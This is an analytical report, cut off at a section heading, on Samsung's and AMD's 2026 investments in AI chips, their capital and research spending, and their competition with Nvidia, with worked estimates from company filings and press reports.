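# Samsung's and AMD's 2026 investments in AI chips and the contest with Nvidia

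## How AI chips are made and where Nvidia stands

In 2026 Samsung Electronics of South Korea and Advanced Micro Devices (AMD) of California both sharply raised their spending on chips for artificial intelligence. They announced the increases separately, between March and October, and much of the press presented the spending as a challenge to Nvidia, the dominant seller of AI processors. AMD designs processors that compete directly with Nvidia's. Samsung's position is less straightforward, because it makes memory chips that Nvidia buys and also runs factories that make processors to other companies' designs. What either company can achieve with its money depends a good deal on which firms do which jobs in the industry, and most do only one or two.

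The contest centres on AI accelerators, which are processors built for the arithmetic of AI models. That arithmetic is mostly multiplying large grids of numbers. Most of the individual multiplications can be done at the same time, so a chip with thousands of small calculating units finishes them far faster than a CPU, the general-purpose processor in an ordinary computer. The most common accelerators descend from graphics chips and are still called graphics processing units, or GPUs. Nvidia's newest generation is Rubin. AMD sells its accelerators under the Instinct brand, and its main 2026 model for large AI systems is the MI455X.

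Accelerators do two kinds of work, training and inference. Training sets a model's parameters, the billions of adjustable numbers that determine its output. For a language model, the training program compares the model's predictions of what comes next in a text with the actual text, then adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. This process repeats for weeks or months across thousands of accelerators. Inference runs the finished model to answer requests. The model reads and writes text in tokens, each roughly a short word or part of a longer one, and usually produces an answer one token at a time.

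Developers pay to train a model before it earns anything, then pay for inference each time a user asks a question. Sellers therefore quote inference by the token. In August, for example, AMD (2026) advertised its new system on "inference tokens per dollar". It is hard to establish how much of the demand for accelerators comes from each kind of work, because Nvidia does not report revenue from training and inference separately (Blackwood, 2026, *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion*).

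### From a design to a working rack

The MI455X is a convenient chip to follow through production, because its path crosses most of the companies that matter here.

An AI chip starts as a design. AMD and Nvidia are both fabless companies, meaning that they design chips and pay others to make them. Engineers describe the circuits in code, simulate them, and turn the result into a physical layout of many billions of transistors. This takes years, and a mistake found only after manufacture can add months more. AMD sends the finished design to the manufacturer as a set of files.

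The files go to a foundry, a company that makes chips designed by other companies. Over months, the foundry prints the circuit pattern layer by layer onto a disc of silicon called a wafer, then cuts the wafer into separate chips, or dies. A speck of dust or a slight misprint can ruin a die, and larger dies are more likely to contain a flaw. The printing machines can also expose only a limited area at once. Designers of large accelerators therefore split the processor into several dies and join them afterwards.

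The Taiwanese company TSMC makes the leading accelerators of both Nvidia and AMD. Samsung runs a competing foundry, and in March 2026 Techzine reported that Samsung and AMD were discussing whether Samsung might make some of AMD's future products. AMD depends on outside factories and warns investors that they may not deliver its products on time or in sufficient quantity.

A fast processor is of little use if it has to wait for data, so the next component is high-bandwidth memory (HBM). An HBM maker stacks memory dies on top of one another and runs thousands of tiny vertical wires through the pile. The 2026 generation, HBM4, has 2,048 data connections per stack, where an ordinary DDR5 memory module has 64. Techzine gives 11.7 gigabits per second as the rate at which Samsung's HBM4 passed its qualification tests. If each connection runs at that rate, one stack delivers

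2,048 × 11.7 ÷ 8 ≈ 3,000 gigabytes per second,

which is some tens of times what the ordinary module manages. An accelerator carries several such stacks.

Three companies make HBM: South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung, and America's Micron. Samsung supplies HBM4 for the MI455X and has also shipped it to Nvidia. Techzine put SK Hynix's share of the HBM market at 57% and Samsung's at about 22%, but the figures date from the early months of HBM4 and may have changed since.

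A circuit board cannot carry the thousands of connections between the memory and the processor, so the memory has to sit within millimetres of the processor. Advanced packaging is the step that puts it there. The processor dies and HBM stacks usually lie side by side on an interposer, a thin layer with much finer wiring than a circuit board can hold. The interposer sits on a substrate, which spreads the connections out far enough for a board to take them. A bad joint at this stage can waste a good processor and several good memory stacks.

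TSMC does much of this packaging itself, but lesser-known companies also contribute. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion*, a copy of Nvidia's November results, lists several with which Nvidia plans to expand manufacturing. Amkor and Siliconware package and test chips, King Yuan tests them, and Ibiden and Unimicron make substrates. Samsung Electro-Mechanics, an affiliate of Samsung Electronics, also makes substrates.

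The packaged accelerator then goes into a rack. The largest models do not fit on one chip, so operators spread them over many. These chips have to exchange partial results constantly, so Nvidia and AMD now sell rack-scale systems, which are cabinets of accelerators, CPUs and networking equipment that operators run as one machine. Helios, AMD's system, combines MI450-series accelerators with AMD's Epyc server CPUs. Nvidia's current system is the Vera Rubin NVL72, named for its 72 GPUs.

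AMD also relies on other companies to assemble its Helios systems. It designed Helios with Meta and Microsoft and sells the components to the manufacturers, according to Morgan (2026) in *AMD Catches The Agentic AI Wave And Will Ride It Up Masterfully*. AMD briefly owned the server-manufacturing business of ZT Systems but sold it in late 2025. Kovar (2026) reports in *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand* that HPE, Dell, Lenovo and Supermicro are among the firms due to begin shipping Helios in the last quarter of 2026.

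Customers had the first racks of both kinds running by the autumn, and Microsoft and Oracle have both. Morgan thinks AMD will match Nvidia's rack design only with Helios in late 2026, which would make AMD late to complete systems even where its individual chips compare well. Blackwood argues that a big installation pays off only if the operator can keep all of it busy, which depends on networking, cooling and power as well as the GPU.

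CUDA is Nvidia's software platform for writing programs that run on its GPUs. Nvidia has also built a large collection of ready-made libraries around it, which Morgan describes as closed source. AMD's counterpart, ROCm, is open software, and version 10 came out in the third quarter of 2026. Code tuned for CUDA needs converting and retesting before it runs well on AMD's chips, so switching takes engineers' time as well as new hardware.

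### Three kinds of spending

A chip company's accounts separate several kinds of spending on its future that news reports tend to group together as "investment". The differences matter when one company owns factories and another does not.

Capital expenditure is money spent on buildings and equipment. Research spending goes mostly to engineers and the tools and trial chips they use, and a company generally deducts it from profit in the period when it is spent. A purchase commitment is a contract to buy future supply and does not count as capital expenditure. The company records the parts as inventory when they arrive, and as a cost when it sells the product that contains them.

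Samsung owns memory plants and a foundry, so capital expenditure accounts for a large part of its investment in AI chips. It accounts for very little of AMD's, because TSMC buys the printing machines that make AMD's processors and AMD pays for their use through the price of each wafer. AMD's own investment shows up in research and development, on which it spent $2.53 billion in the second quarter of 2026, a third more than a year earlier and about 22% of its revenue.

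Nvidia's purchase commitments totalled $279 billion in late August, mainly for long-term memory contracts with suppliers including Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, according to 정 (2026), *엔비디아, 공급망 확보 약정 386조원…"주로 메모리 조달*, a report for the Korean news agency Yonhap. By November the total had reached $390 billion, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), an automated digest of Nvidia's filing with the US securities regulator. If the digest is right, the commitments grew by $111 billion in one quarter, nearly as much as Nvidia's revenue for that quarter. More contracts may follow. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Expands Commitments With Supply Chain Partners to Support AI Infrastructure Buildout* reports that, the day after its results, Nvidia announced wider commitments to a group of suppliers that includes Amkor, the electronics assembler Foxconn and the substrate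 maker Kinsus.

Adding such sums across companies risks double counting. When Nvidia promises to buy memory and Samsung builds a production line to supply it, Nvidia's commitment and Samsung's capital expenditure both go toward the same future chips.

### Nvidia's position in November 2026

On 17 November Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended on 25 October, about double that of a year earlier. Data-centre products brought in $107.6 billion, up 110%. Everything else Nvidia sells, including the gaming graphics cards it first became known for, brought in about $8.2 billion. Operating profit was 67% of revenue.

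Nvidia expects revenue of about $130 billion in the following quarter, and its forecast assumes no sales of data-centre processors to China. An extra week makes that quarter's growth look a little higher; over fourteen weeks, revenue per week would be about 4% more than in the quarter before. Nvidia also expects its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of its products, to fall from 74.8% to between 71% and 72%. Blackwood had already noticed a very small dip in the October quarter and thought it worth watching, because complete racks include memory, networking and other parts whose costs differ from the processor's.

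AMD's nearest comparable quarter ended about a month earlier, on 26 September, according to ServerNews' *Квартальная выручка AMD в ЦОД-сегменте взлетела вдвое* (2026). The AMD figures below come from Blackwood's *AMD reports third-quarter revenue of $13.4 billion, up 45% Y-Y* (2026).

| | Nvidia | AMD |
|---|---|---|
| Quarter ended | 25 October 2026 | 26 September 2026 |
| Total revenue | $115.8 billion | $13.4 billion |
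| Operating income | $77.5 billion | $2.8 billion |
| Data-centre revenue | $107.6 billion | $8.5 billion |
| Change on a year earlier | +110% | +97% |
| Change on the previous quarter | +21% | +27% |

Nvidia's data-centre business is between twelve and thirteen times the size of AMD's. Its revenue grew by nearly $19 billion from one quarter to the next, more than twice AMD's entire data-centre revenue. The comparison slightly favours Nvidia because its figures are a month later than AMD's, and its revenue has recently been growing by 6% or 7% a month.

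A larger distortion runs the other way, because AMD's figure includes its Epyc server CPUs, which are a big business and go into many machines that contain no accelerator. AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, told analysts that server sales to cloud companies and to other enterprises had both more than doubled over the year, Kovar reports. If the CPU part of the segment more than doubled while the whole grew by 97%, the rest, which is mostly Instinct accelerators, must have grown by less than 97%. AMD therefore probably lost ground to Nvidia in accelerators over the year. But the MI455X had only just begun shipping in volume that quarter, and Su expects Helios deployments to rise substantially in the next one.

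Nvidia's share of the accelerator market is harder to determine than its revenue. It can be estimated roughly from data-centre revenue, where Nvidia has about 93% of the combined total for Nvidia and AMD. That total also includes both companies' CPUs and Nvidia's networking equipment. If Nvidia's revenue is reduced by an arbitrary fifth to allow for these other products, and AMD's is left unchanged, Nvidia's share is still 91%.

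The combined accelerator sales of Nvidia and AMD leave out custom chips, each designed for one large buyer. Google and Amazon design accelerators for their own data centres, and OpenAI is preparing its first custom accelerator systems, for which, according to Kovar, it has chosen AMD's Epyc as the CPU. If the owner keeps the chips for its own use, there may be no sale to count, and an analyst has to estimate what they would have cost. Nvidia's share of all accelerators must therefore be lower than its share against AMD alone. The size of the difference depends on that estimate and on whether the analyst counts dollars, chips or computing power.

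The ratio between the two businesses is a better guide to whether AMD is catching up. It was just under 12 to 1 a year earlier, about 13 to 1 in the previous quarter, and 12.6 to 1 in the latest. Morgan wrote in August that AMD was growing with the market and taking none of Nvidia's share of AI systems, and the autumn results are consistent with that.

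## What Samsung and AMD have announced

Samsung and AMD have a memorandum on working together, but the announcements below are separate, and none of the sums is a joint investment. The August news was AMD's second-quarter results, released on the 4th, and Samsung's half-year report.

The sums also differ in how firm they are. The companies have already spent some of the money and owe some to others under contract. They have budgeted some for the year but can still change those plans. The largest sums are only targets for future years, and nobody yet knows what the chip market will look like then.

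| Company | Sum | What it is for | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung | more than 110 trillion won | facilities and research in 2026 (March plan) | budgeted |
| Samsung | about 2,450 trillion won | investment in South Korea, 2026 to 2040 | aspired to |
| Samsung | 84.4 trillion won | facilities in 2026 (October figure) | budgeted, with 56.9 trillion spent by September |
| AMD | about $1.8 billion | capital expenditure, January to September 2026 | spent |
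| AMD | more than $10 billion | Taiwan | aspired to |
| AMD | "tens of billions" | supply chain | probably purchases, part of them contracted |
| AMD | $5 billion | stake in Anthropic | contracted |
| AMD | $1 billion | shares in Meta | spent |

### Samsung's March plan

In March, Samsung said it would spend more than 110 trillion won in 2026. Bloomberg's *Samsung to Invest Record $73 Billion in AI Chip Comeback Bid* (2026) describes this as money for chip capacity and research, 22% more than the year before. Samsung hoped to use it to retake the lead in AI memory from SK Hynix. *Samsung Electronics (005930 KS) plans in excess of KRW 110tln*, a headline from the market-news service Newsquawk, describes the spending more broadly as capital expenditure and research, without mentioning chips. It adds that Samsung was looking for acquisitions in robots, medical technology, car electronics and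 air conditioning.

Samsung's figures for 2025 show which description is closer. The company spent 52.7 trillion won on facilities that year, according to Samsung Electronics' *FY 2025 CAPEX Results* (2026). It spent another 37.75 trillion on research, a figure that comes from 박 (2026), in *삼성전자, 3분기 누적 매출 500조 돌파…반도체 매출 314% 급증*, a Korean news report on Samsung's accounts. Raising the total by 22% gives

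(52.7 + 37.75) × 1.22 ≈ 110.3 trillion won.

The match is close enough that the March plan must cover the whole company. The research figure includes work on phones, televisions and displays as well as chips. About 5 trillion won of the 2025 facilities spending also went to things other than chip plants, including 2.8 trillion won for Samsung's display business. The plan's chip portion is therefore smaller than 110 trillion won, but how much smaller is hard to estimate because the research total is not split between chips and everything else.

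Newsquawk's headline also gives 65 trillion won as the market's expectation, but that figure was probably a forecast for facilities alone, while Samsung's plan covers both facilities and research. Samsung spent about 90 trillion won on the two together in 2025, and analysts are unlikely to have expected that total to fall by more than a quarter in the middle of a memory boom. The headline's comparison therefore probably overstates how far the plan exceeded expectations.

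The comparison with TSMC has a similar problem. Bloomberg pointed out that Samsung's plan, worth $73.3 billion at the time, was larger than the roughly $50 billion that TSMC had set aside for the year. But Samsung's figure includes research, while TSMC's covers only capital expenditure. If Samsung had kept research spending at its 2025 level, it would have had about 72 trillion won left for facilities, including display factories. That was about $48 billion at Bloomberg's exchange rate, slightly less than TSMC's budget, and any increase in research spending would have left less for facilities.

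Even the corrected comparison is of limited use for judging Samsung as a rival to TSMC. Samsung divides its chip budget between a foundry and a much larger memory business, and only the foundry competes with TSMC for processor orders.

### The plan to 2040

Samsung Electronics' *Future Business Management Plan*, a stock-exchange filing published on 29 June, sets out a far larger "domestic investment vision" of about 2,450 trillion won from the start of 2026 to the end of 2040. About 2,100 trillion won of that is for chips.

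The filing breaks down the total in a single line with ambiguous punctuation. Samsung lists 1,650 trillion won for its existing chip sites and the chip cluster at Yongin, south of Seoul. After a slash, it lists 400 trillion won for Gwangju, a city in the south-west, and after another slash, "DX, Display and other businesses" with no separate amount. (DX is the division that makes phones, televisions and appliances.) An automated summary on Investegate, a website that republishes company announcements, treats the 400 trillion won as covering both Gwangju and these other businesses. The parts would then add up to only 2,050 trillion won, 400 trillion short of the planned total.

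It makes more sense to read the 400 trillion as Gwangju's alone. Samsung plans an advanced chip cluster there, so the chip spending would be

1,650 + 400 = 2,050 trillion won,

which is near enough to "approximately 2,100 trillion". The other 350 to 400 trillion won would then go to phones, displays and the remaining businesses. Samsung also names two smaller projects without putting a price on either: a plant for high-bandwidth memory at Onyang, and a production line for humanoid robots in Gumi.

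Some news reports gave a higher total. The Chinese newspaper 每日经济新闻 put it at 2,655 trillion won in a June headline, which is also listed beside its article *三星电子第三季度净利润75.21万亿韩元，预估89.06万亿韩元* (2026). Shaik (2026), in *Samsung is investing $1.72 trillion to prepare infrastructure for the AI era*, gives 2,665 trillion, and one of the two figures is presumably a misprint. Shaik attributes the whole sum to Samsung Electronics but includes batteries and shipbuilding, which are businesses of other Samsung group companies. The extra 200 trillion won or so is most likely theirs, so the figure in Samsung Electronics' own filing is the better one to use for that company.

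No supplier or investor could hold Samsung to its 15-year figure, which the company calls a "guideline for reference" that depends on market conditions. Samsung left blank the spaces on the form for the dates of a board resolution and a progress report. It presented the plan at a government briefing in the presidential office on three national "mega projects", an occasion where a large total is welcome and no one expects a schedule. None of this means that Samsung is insincere, since it clearly intends to keep building chip plants in South Korea for a long time.

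Dividing the chip figure evenly over the period gives

2,100 ÷ 15 = 140 trillion won a year.

Samsung has budgeted 76.8 trillion won for chip facilities in 2026. Its 15-year plan totals 2,100 trillion won, which averages about 1.8 times that amount a year. Samsung could reach the total by increasing spending steadily from the 2026 level by about 8% a year, which would bring annual spending to around 226 trillion won in 2040. Part of that growth would be inflation, because the plan's figures are presumably not adjusted for it.

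The June plan covers only South Korea, while the 2026 budget includes Samsung's foundry in Taylor, Texas. Domestic chip spending is therefore starting from less than 76.8 trillion won and would have to grow faster than 8%. However, Samsung's filing refers to "investment" without limiting it to facilities. If Samsung was counting research, as it did in March, the plan is much less ambitious than it looks. The full 2,450 trillion won would average about 163 trillion a year over 15 years, slightly more than the roughly 140 trillion Samsung is on course to spend on facilities and research in 2026, and inflation alone could account for the difference.

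### What Samsung has spent so far

Samsung's actual capital expenditure began slowly and then jumped. *三星电子财报会实录* (2026), 东方财富网's Chinese transcript of the company's October call with analysts, gives the quarterly figures through September. The table's figure for the last quarter is what remains of the annual budget.

| Trillion won | All facilities | Chip facilities |
|---|---|---|
| 2025, spent | 52.7 | 47.5 |
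| January to June 2026, spent | 27.9 | 25.6 |
| July to September 2026, spent | 29.0 | 27.2 |
| October to December 2026, left in the budget | 27.5 | 24.0 |
| 2026, budgeted | 84.4 | 76.8 |

Samsung spent more on chip facilities in the third quarter than in the whole of the first half, and its total for the quarter was about three times the figure for the same months of 2025. Despite the March plan, its half-year report in August had shown spending at barely the previous year's pace, with 25.6 trillion won going to chip plants, compared with 47.5 trillion in all of 2025. The full-year budget for chip facilities is now 62% above what Samsung spent in 2025, a figure that *三星电子Q3营收再创新高，季度营业利润首次破百万亿韩元，但净利仍低于预期* (鲍, 2026) also supports.

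Samsung could spend more or less than the budget, though last year it exceeded its forecast. Samsung Electronics' *Announcement of Capex Plan for FY 2025* (2025), dated 30 October, put that year's spending on facilities at 47.4 trillion won. The company spent 52.7 trillion, 11% more, even though only two months of the year remained when it made the forecast.

Research has grown quickly too. Samsung spent 41.8 trillion won on it from January to September, as 박 reports, which is already more than in the whole of 2025. Together with the 56.9 trillion won that went on facilities, this took Samsung to almost 99 trillion by the end of September. If research in the last quarter matches the third quarter's 14.4 trillion, the year's total will be

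84.4 + 41.8 + 14.4 ≈ 141 trillion won.

That would be 28% above the 110 trillion won that Samsung named in March and 55% above 2025. Samsung can afford it, as it also expects to return 90 to 110 trillion won to shareholders for 2026, more than it is spending on facilities.

Samsung has also changed what it is buying. It described its 2025 chip spending mainly as a move to more advanced production processes and an upgrade of existing lines. In October 2026 its executives told analysts that the increase in memory spending was for new plants and other AI infrastructure, and that the increase in foundry spending was mostly for Taylor. New plants require heavy spending before they produce anything, while upgraded lines can raise output sooner, so money spent in 2026 may take longer to increase chip production than the same amount did in 2025.

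Samsung did not tell analysts how the 76.8 trillion won divides between memory and the foundry, or how much of it is for AI. The AI share may be impossible to separate in a useful way. High-bandwidth memory begins as DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers and phones, and a plant that makes DRAM wafers can supply several products. Samsung also makes flash memory for storage, which both AI data centres and other customers buy in quantity. Calling the whole budget an investment in AI chips, as some headlines do, is imprecise, although Samsung gives demand from AI as the main reason for the increase.

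### AMD's buildings and equipment

AMD's capital expenditure is far smaller than these figures, but it has risen faster. AMD spent $808 million on property and equipment in the second quarter of 2026, nearly three times the $282 million it spent a year earlier. In the first half of 2026 it spent $1,197 million, up from $494 million in the first half of 2025.

Much of this spending must be expansion. A company that only replaced old equipment would spend about as much as its depreciation, the accounting charge for the wear and ageing of what it already owns. AMD's depreciation was $427 million over the six months, while the value of its property and equipment rose by almost half, from $2.3 billion to $3.4 billion. AMD's release does not itemise the purchases, but a fabless company would normally buy things like laboratories, test equipment, offices and computers for simulating new designs.

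AMD gave no forecast of capital expenditure for the year. Its August outlook was limited to the next quarter's revenue and gross margin. The third-quarter figure can be worked out from its cash flow. The business generated $1,202 million of cash from its operations in the quarter, according to Pawar (2026), in *AMD Q3 2026 Earnings*. Free cash flow, which is what remains after capital expenditure, was $554 million. AMD therefore spent

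1,202 − 554 = $648 million

on property and equipment, about a fifth less than in the second quarter. The total for nine months was roughly $1.85 billion.

The increase in AMD's spending over 2025 is large and well documented, but the company's 2026 results don't compare the spending with earlier years. AMD may have spent more when it owned chip factories, which are expensive. It separated them in 2009 into the company that became GlobalFoundries. Establishing whether the 2026 spending is a record would require the accounts from AMD's manufacturing years.

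AMD spent $4.9 billion on research in the first half, 36% more than a year earlier and still about four times its capital expenditure. The company sells designs, so this spending is the most likely to determine how good its next accelerator is.

### AMD's money for suppliers and customers

The sums mentioned for AMD's supply chain are larger. AMD has a plan for more than $10 billion in Taiwan, and in Seoul in October Lisa Su spoke of tens of billions of dollars across the supply chain. Neither sum can be mostly capital expenditure of the kind in AMD's accounts, unless it is spread over a very long period. At its rate in the first nine months of 2026, AMD would take about four years to spend $10 billion on property and equipment worldwide, and all the property and equipment it owned in June was worth $3.4 billion.

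The obvious alternative is that most of the money pays for parts and for capacity at other companies' factories. "Tens of billions" is about what AMD would expect to pay its suppliers anyway. It forecast revenue of $17 billion for the fourth quarter, as Pawar reports. If the adjusted gross margin stays at the third quarter's 56%, the direct cost of those products will be

17 × 0.44 ≈ $7.5 billion,

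or $30 billion over a year at the same rate. Su's remark may therefore describe the ordinary cost of a business growing this fast. That does not make the money unimportant, because suppliers are more willing to expand when a customer promises to buy. But adding it to Samsung's spending on plants would double-count whatever part of it pays Samsung for HBM4.

AMD's purchase commitments are the better measure of how much future spending it has locked in, but its August release does not include a total. Nvidia's commitments had reached about $390 billion by November, and its data-centre business was 12.6 times the size of AMD's. Scaling by that ratio gives a crude estimate of about $31 billion for AMD. The real number could easily be half or twice that. Nvidia can afford to reserve memory years ahead, whereas AMD might have signed shorter contracts, or unusually large ones to prepare for Helios.

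AMD's balance sheet shows the growth in purchases that have already arrived. Between December and June, the amount it owed to suppliers rose from $2.9 billion to $5.4 billion, while its inventories rose only from $7.9 billion to $8.5 billion. Wheatley (2026) reports in *AMD beats expectations as agentic AI sparks its data center revenue growth* that Su told analysts in November that AMD had secured the wafers, substrates, packaging and memory it needed. She had met TSMC and other suppliers in Taiwan the month before, and said afterwards that AMD planned to increase its supply substantially over the coming year, but she gave no figure.

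AMD has given more exact figures for its investments in its customers. It has committed $5 billion to Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, and Meta disclosed in October that AMD had put $1 billion into Meta's latest share offering, according to Wheatley. Together these sums are more than three times AMD's capital expenditure for the first nine months of the year, and about 46% of the $13.1 billion it held in cash and short-term investments at the end of June.

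Both companies buy AMD's products. Anthropic agreed in the summer to install MI450-series accelerators that would draw up to two gigawatts of electrical power, and Meta already has Helios racks running. Some of AMD's investment could therefore come back to it as sales. The investment may still be sensible if it persuades a major AI developer to adapt its software to AMD's chips. But the $6 billion belongs in a separate category from spending on chip production, because AMD receives shares for it and the money does not necessarily fund a factory.

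AMD has also been buying companies. In the second quarter it acquired MEXT, whose software predicts which data a program will need next so that a computer can use its memory better. AMD spent $129 million in cash on acquisitions that quarter. It has since agreed to buy World Labs, for its research on AI models, and Taalas, which designs specialised chips for inference. Blackwood noted in early November that both deals were still subject to closing conditions.

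### The two companies on one scale

Both companies have published their actual spending for the first half of 2026, so the two can be compared directly for that period. Samsung's figures must be converted into dollars, and the exchange rate moved considerably during the year. Bloomberg's conversion in March implies about 1,500 won to the dollar. In late October, Nam (2026), in *Samsung Electronics' Q3 dividend jumps 12-fold, investors remain disappointed*, used about 1,333. The 25.6 trillion won that Samsung spent on chip facilities is worth $17 billion at the first rate and $19 billion at the second. The table uses a rate midway between them.

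| January to June 2026 | Samsung | AMD |
|---|---|---|
| Capital expenditure (for Samsung, chip facilities only) | about $18 billion | $1.2 billion |
| Research, whole company | about $19 billion | $4.9 billion |
| Revenue, whole company | about $216 billion | $21.8 billion |

Samsung's capital expenditure was about 15 times AMD's. The multiple was closer to 30 in the third quarter, when Samsung's building accelerated and AMD's spending fell.

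AMD's capital expenditure leaves out what it pays toward TSMC's factories, so Samsung is not necessarily making fifteen or thirty times AMD's effort in AI chips. In the first half, AMD's product costs, excluding an accounting charge for past acquisitions, were $9.6 billion, eight times its capital expenditure. Some of that money repaid TSMC for buildings and machines. If AMD owned the equipment that makes its processors, its capital expenditure would be far higher and its product costs lower for the same number of chips.

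Adding research spending to the first row of the table narrows the gap to six to one, with Samsung at about $37 billion and AMD at $6.1 billion. That ratio still overstates how much more Samsung spends on AI chips, because its research also covers phones, televisions and appliances, and its chip plants supply memory for almost every kind of electronic device. Some of AMD's research goes to processors for personal computers and games consoles, but AMD gets well over half of its revenue from data centres.

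Samsung's revenue was about ten times AMD's in the half, but AMD invested a larger share of its revenue. Samsung spent 9% of its revenue on facilities of all kinds and another 9% on research, while AMD spent 5.5% on property and equipment and nearly 23% on research.

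## Three views of what the money will achieve

Opinions about what this spending will achieve fall roughly into three groups. Some people expect AMD and other challengers to take a substantial share of the accelerator market from Nvidia. Others expect every supplier to grow while Nvidia stays far ahead. Still others suspect that the industry is building more than its customers will pay for. These views can overlap. Morgan, for example, expects AMD to end up with about a third of the market but thinks it is taking nothing from Nvidia at present.

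### AMD's case for a larger share

AMD's argument starts with the size of the market. At its Advancing AI event in San Francisco in July, AMD (2026) presented these forecasts:

| Worldwide sales | 2025 | 2030 | Growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-centre accelerators | about $200 billion | about $1.4 trillion | over 45% |
| Data-centre CPUs | about $26 billion | about $220 billion | over 50% |
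| All computing chips, including those for PCs and embedded devices | $365 billion | about $2 trillion | about 40% |

AMD (2026) dates the $2 trillion to 2030 in its press release for the event, and Lisa Su repeated that date on the second-quarter call in August, according to StatementDog's transcript, *超微半導體 (AMD) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026). Some press reports give 2028, perhaps confusing the figure with an older AMD forecast that ran to that year.

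Accelerators and data-centre CPUs account for about $1.6 trillion of the 2030 total. Everything else, mostly chips for PCs and embedded devices such as network equipment and robots, would have to grow from about $140 billion to between $300 billion and $400 billion. That looks ambitious, given that Kovar reports Su said in November that AMD was planning for PC shipments to fall by a double-digit percentage in 2027. But the accelerator forecast doesn't depend on PCs, and it matters far more to the contest with Nvidia.

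Su gave two main reasons for expecting so much growth in accelerators. The computing power that developers use to train advanced models has grown about fivefold every year since 2020, and inference is growing faster still. Morgan (2026), in *The Money AMD Is Chasing With Its Rackscale AI System Roadmaps*, reports her estimate that inference made up 40% of the accelerator market in 2024 and 50% in 2025, and will make up 60% in 2026. AI agents, which are programs that carry out a task in many steps, add to the demand because they call a model repeatedly. They also need CPUs to run the software tools that the model uses.

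A year earlier Su had forecast an accelerator market of $500 billion by 2028, a figure that she now thinks "looks conservative", according to Burke (2026), in *AMD Advancing AI 2026*. Going from $500 billion to $1.4 trillion sounds like a near tripling, but most of the difference comes from the two extra years. If the market grew evenly from $200 billion in 2025 to $1.4 trillion in 2030, it would reach

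200 × 7^(3/5) ≈ $640 billion

in 2028, less than 30% above the old forecast.

AMD's CPU forecast has changed much more. In November 2025 the company expected the market to grow about 18% a year, to about $60 billion in 2030. On its first-quarter call in 2026, AMD (2026) raised the figure to more than $120 billion, and by July it was $220 billion. Because the forecast nearly quadrupled in eight months, it is weak evidence of the market's size in 2030, even if AMD has the direction right.

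These forecasts can also differ in scope. The $1 trillion compute market that AMD described in November 2025 included processors, the HBM sold with them and certain networking chips, but no software (The Next Platform, 2025).

A growing market would make AMD bigger without giving it a larger share. Even a fixed 5% of $1.4 trillion would be $70 billion a year, and AMD is on course for only about $52 billion from all its products in 2026. But Su told analysts in August that she expected AMD to grow "well above the market". She forecast that data-centre revenue would more than double in 2027 and that server CPU revenue would rise by more than 70%. If CPUs grow by about that much, accelerators must more than double. AMD's own forecast has the accelerator market growing by about 48% a year, so AMD's share of it would be multiplied by at least

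2 ÷ 1.48 ≈ 1.35.

That is a gain of a third in a single year, although from a single-digit starting point.

By November Su expected AMD's total revenue to grow by more than 80% in 2027, with about 80% of that year's revenue coming from data centres, according to 박 (2026) in *AMD, 데이터센터 매출 97%↑…리사 수 "내년 매출 80% 이상 성장*. Starting from $52 billion, that would mean at least $94 billion, including about $75 billion from data centres.

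To explain why customers would choose AMD, Su argues that no one company can serve a market this large, GamesBeat reports. AMD has built Helios, its rack-scale system, on open standards so that a buyer can combine equipment from several makers. The standards include UALink, which connects chips within a rack, and Ultra Ethernet, which connects racks. AMD plans a new generation every year, with the MI500 series in 2027 and the MI600 series in 2028.

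Software has long been AMD's weak point, and the company hopes AI will help fix it. In July it introduced ROCm.ai, which gives coding agents such as Claude and Codex the knowledge they need to write, convert and tune programs for AMD's chips. Anthropic has agreed to work with AMD on the same problem. If agents can do most of the conversion, customers will need much less engineering time to leave Nvidia's CUDA software, and Nvidia will lose some of the protection that software provides.

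### The comparison with Intel

*AMD leans on Helios and hyperscaler deals to press its case* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that AMD used its August results to argue that it could repeat in accelerators the gains it had made in server CPUs. Intel dominated server CPUs when AMD launched the first Epyc in 2017. AMD now puts its share of server CPU revenue at 46%.

Morgan, who co-edits The Next Platform, a publication about large computer systems, takes the comparison furthest. He writes that catching Intel was hard and that AMD did it twice. He thinks dominant companies, and monopolists especially, eventually tend to defend what they have instead of attacking. He regards AMD's late start in racks as an early skirmish in a long war. He expects competition to shift to price and performance for the money, where he thinks AMD is willing to fight and able to win. Nvidia would then move toward selling support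 for its software and for open AI models. The suppliers would eventually divide the accelerator market much as they now divide the CPU market, with "about a third each".

In CPUs, those thirds belong to Intel, AMD and the cloud companies that design their own Arm-based processors. In accelerators, the last third would presumably go to custom chips. Morgan's estimate for CPUs seems to conflict with AMD's figure of 46%, but AMD may be counting only x86 processors, which it and Intel make. If Arm has a third of the whole market, 46% of the rest is about 31% of the total.

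Morgan doesn't say when he expects this to happen. A third of AMD's forecast for 2030 would be about $470 billion a year, nine times AMD's total revenue in 2026, so he can hardly mean by 2030. AMD took nine years to reach its present position in CPUs, and nine years from the launch of Helios would be 2035.

The comparison has several weaknesses, including software. Programs written for Intel's server CPUs generally run on AMD's without conversion because both use the x86 instruction set, but programs tuned for CUDA generally need to be converted to run on AMD's accelerators. Server makers could also put an Epyc processor into a fairly ordinary machine, whereas the buyer of a rack-scale system has to trust AMD's networking, cooling and system software as well as its chips.

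Intel's own factories, where it made its processors, also fell years behind TSMC's in the late 2010s, just as AMD was moving its best CPUs to TSMC. Nvidia doesn't have that problem, because it uses TSMC too. AMD can adopt a new production process sooner, and it uses TSMC's 2-nanometre process for part of the MI455X, but Nvidia can buy the same process, so AMD would have to win mostly on design, software and price.

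Nvidia is also much richer than AMD, which matters if Morgan is right about a price war. If both companies had cut all their prices by 25% in their latest quarters, with the same costs and sales volumes, Nvidia's operating profit would have fallen from $77.5 billion to about $49 billion, still more than half of its reduced revenue. AMD's $2.8 billion profit would have become a loss of about $0.5 billion.

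But the price cut would have cost Nvidia $29 billion in one quarter, more than twice AMD's entire revenue. Nvidia might reasonably prefer to keep its prices up and let AMD have some customers. Morgan expects this defensive behaviour. It could allow AMD to grow for years, but that growth would not prove that AMD could win if Nvidia competed as hard as it could.

### The case for Nvidia keeping its lead

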